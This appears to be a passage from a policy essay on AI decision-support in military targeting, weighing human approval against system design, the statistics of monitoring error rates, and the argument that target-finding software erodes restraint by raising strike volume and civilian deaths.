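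He also doesn't think unfamiliar situations are a reason to rely on the soldier, since they are hard for a person under stress too. He wants senior people to decide in advance how many missed threats to accept in exchange for fewer wrong strikes. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was failing, such as an unexpected change in its pattern of engagements.

A commander should probably set the threshold for a strike before the battle, and the Patriot crew seems to have had too little time to fix classification rules that were too broad. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports similar doubts from witnesses who told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

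But Santoro's argument depends on the operator having no more information than the system, and it weakens when the operator can get more. A recent photograph could have exposed the mistake at Minab, and a late check did catch the false report about the Chinese ship. A person facing an unfamiliar situation can also wait, ask another unit or answer "cannot tell", which may be better than following any decision rule that has to pick a target.

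Monitoring also has limits, because a pattern takes time to appear. Suppose a system's error rate doubles from 10% to 20%, and staff raise an alarm if they find at least 16 errors in 100 checked recommendations. They would detect the change about 87% of the time and raise a false alarm about 4% of the time when nothing had changed. By the time they had checked 100 recommendations at the higher error rate, about 20 would have been wrong, and only individual checks could have stopped the resulting strikes. Finding out which recommendations were wrong would add to the delay.

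Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, accepts that Western militaries cannot keep their current form of oversight at machine speed, but concludes that they should redesign it rather than abandon it. He points to British practice, in which a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it should go ahead. Even a lawful strike on a correctly identified commander might split a coalition or anger people whose help an army needs. Such judgements change with events, so designers cannot settle all of them in advance.

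The disagreement is mostly about how much time there is to decide. When a crew has only seconds, Santoro is probably right that good design matters more than a chance to object. But if a planned target will still be there tomorrow, a late check with new evidence can correct a bad recommendation with little effort.

### When every recommendation is sound

Better design and checks would still leave a problem that Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany call the erosion of restraint. The law of armed conflict permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them. Armies often leave lawful targets alone for moral or practical reasons, or because they have not found them. Software that finds many more targets removes the limit that came from not finding them.

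On Shereshevsky's illustrative figures, software could raise the number of targets found each year from 100 to about 18,000. Suppose an army attacks them all, and each attack is lawful but kills one civilian on average. Civilian deaths would rise from 100 to about 18,000 a year, even if every recommendation were correct and every officer's trust in the software were perfectly calibrated. Greater accuracy may not offset the increase in volume. A 10% error rate on 100 targets means 10 wrong strikes, while a 1% error rate on 18,000 means 180.

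The usual proportionality test may not catch this, because officers apply it to one attack at a time. Each strike might offer enough military advantage to justify the expected harm, even though the same officers would have hesitated to approve the year's total.

One reply is that finding targets is only one limit on violence, because armies also need aircraft, munitions and political support. The software may also help them choose targets that endanger fewer civilians. Shereshevsky presents his argument as theory and leaves open whether armies in bitter urban wars would destroy much less without these systems. The systems should be compared with what the same army would have attacked without them, which may be far more than 100 targets.

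He and Shany consider stricter rules for strikes that use decision-support software. The law could presume a strike illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed numerical limit, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. States would have to agree on what counts as high-value, and an enemy might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians.

A commander could act sooner by setting a weekly limit on total expected civilian harm during a campaign and requiring a senior officer to justify exceeding it. The estimates would be uncertain, and staff might lower them to stay under the limit. But officers would have to choose among lawful targets instead of approving each one as it arrived.
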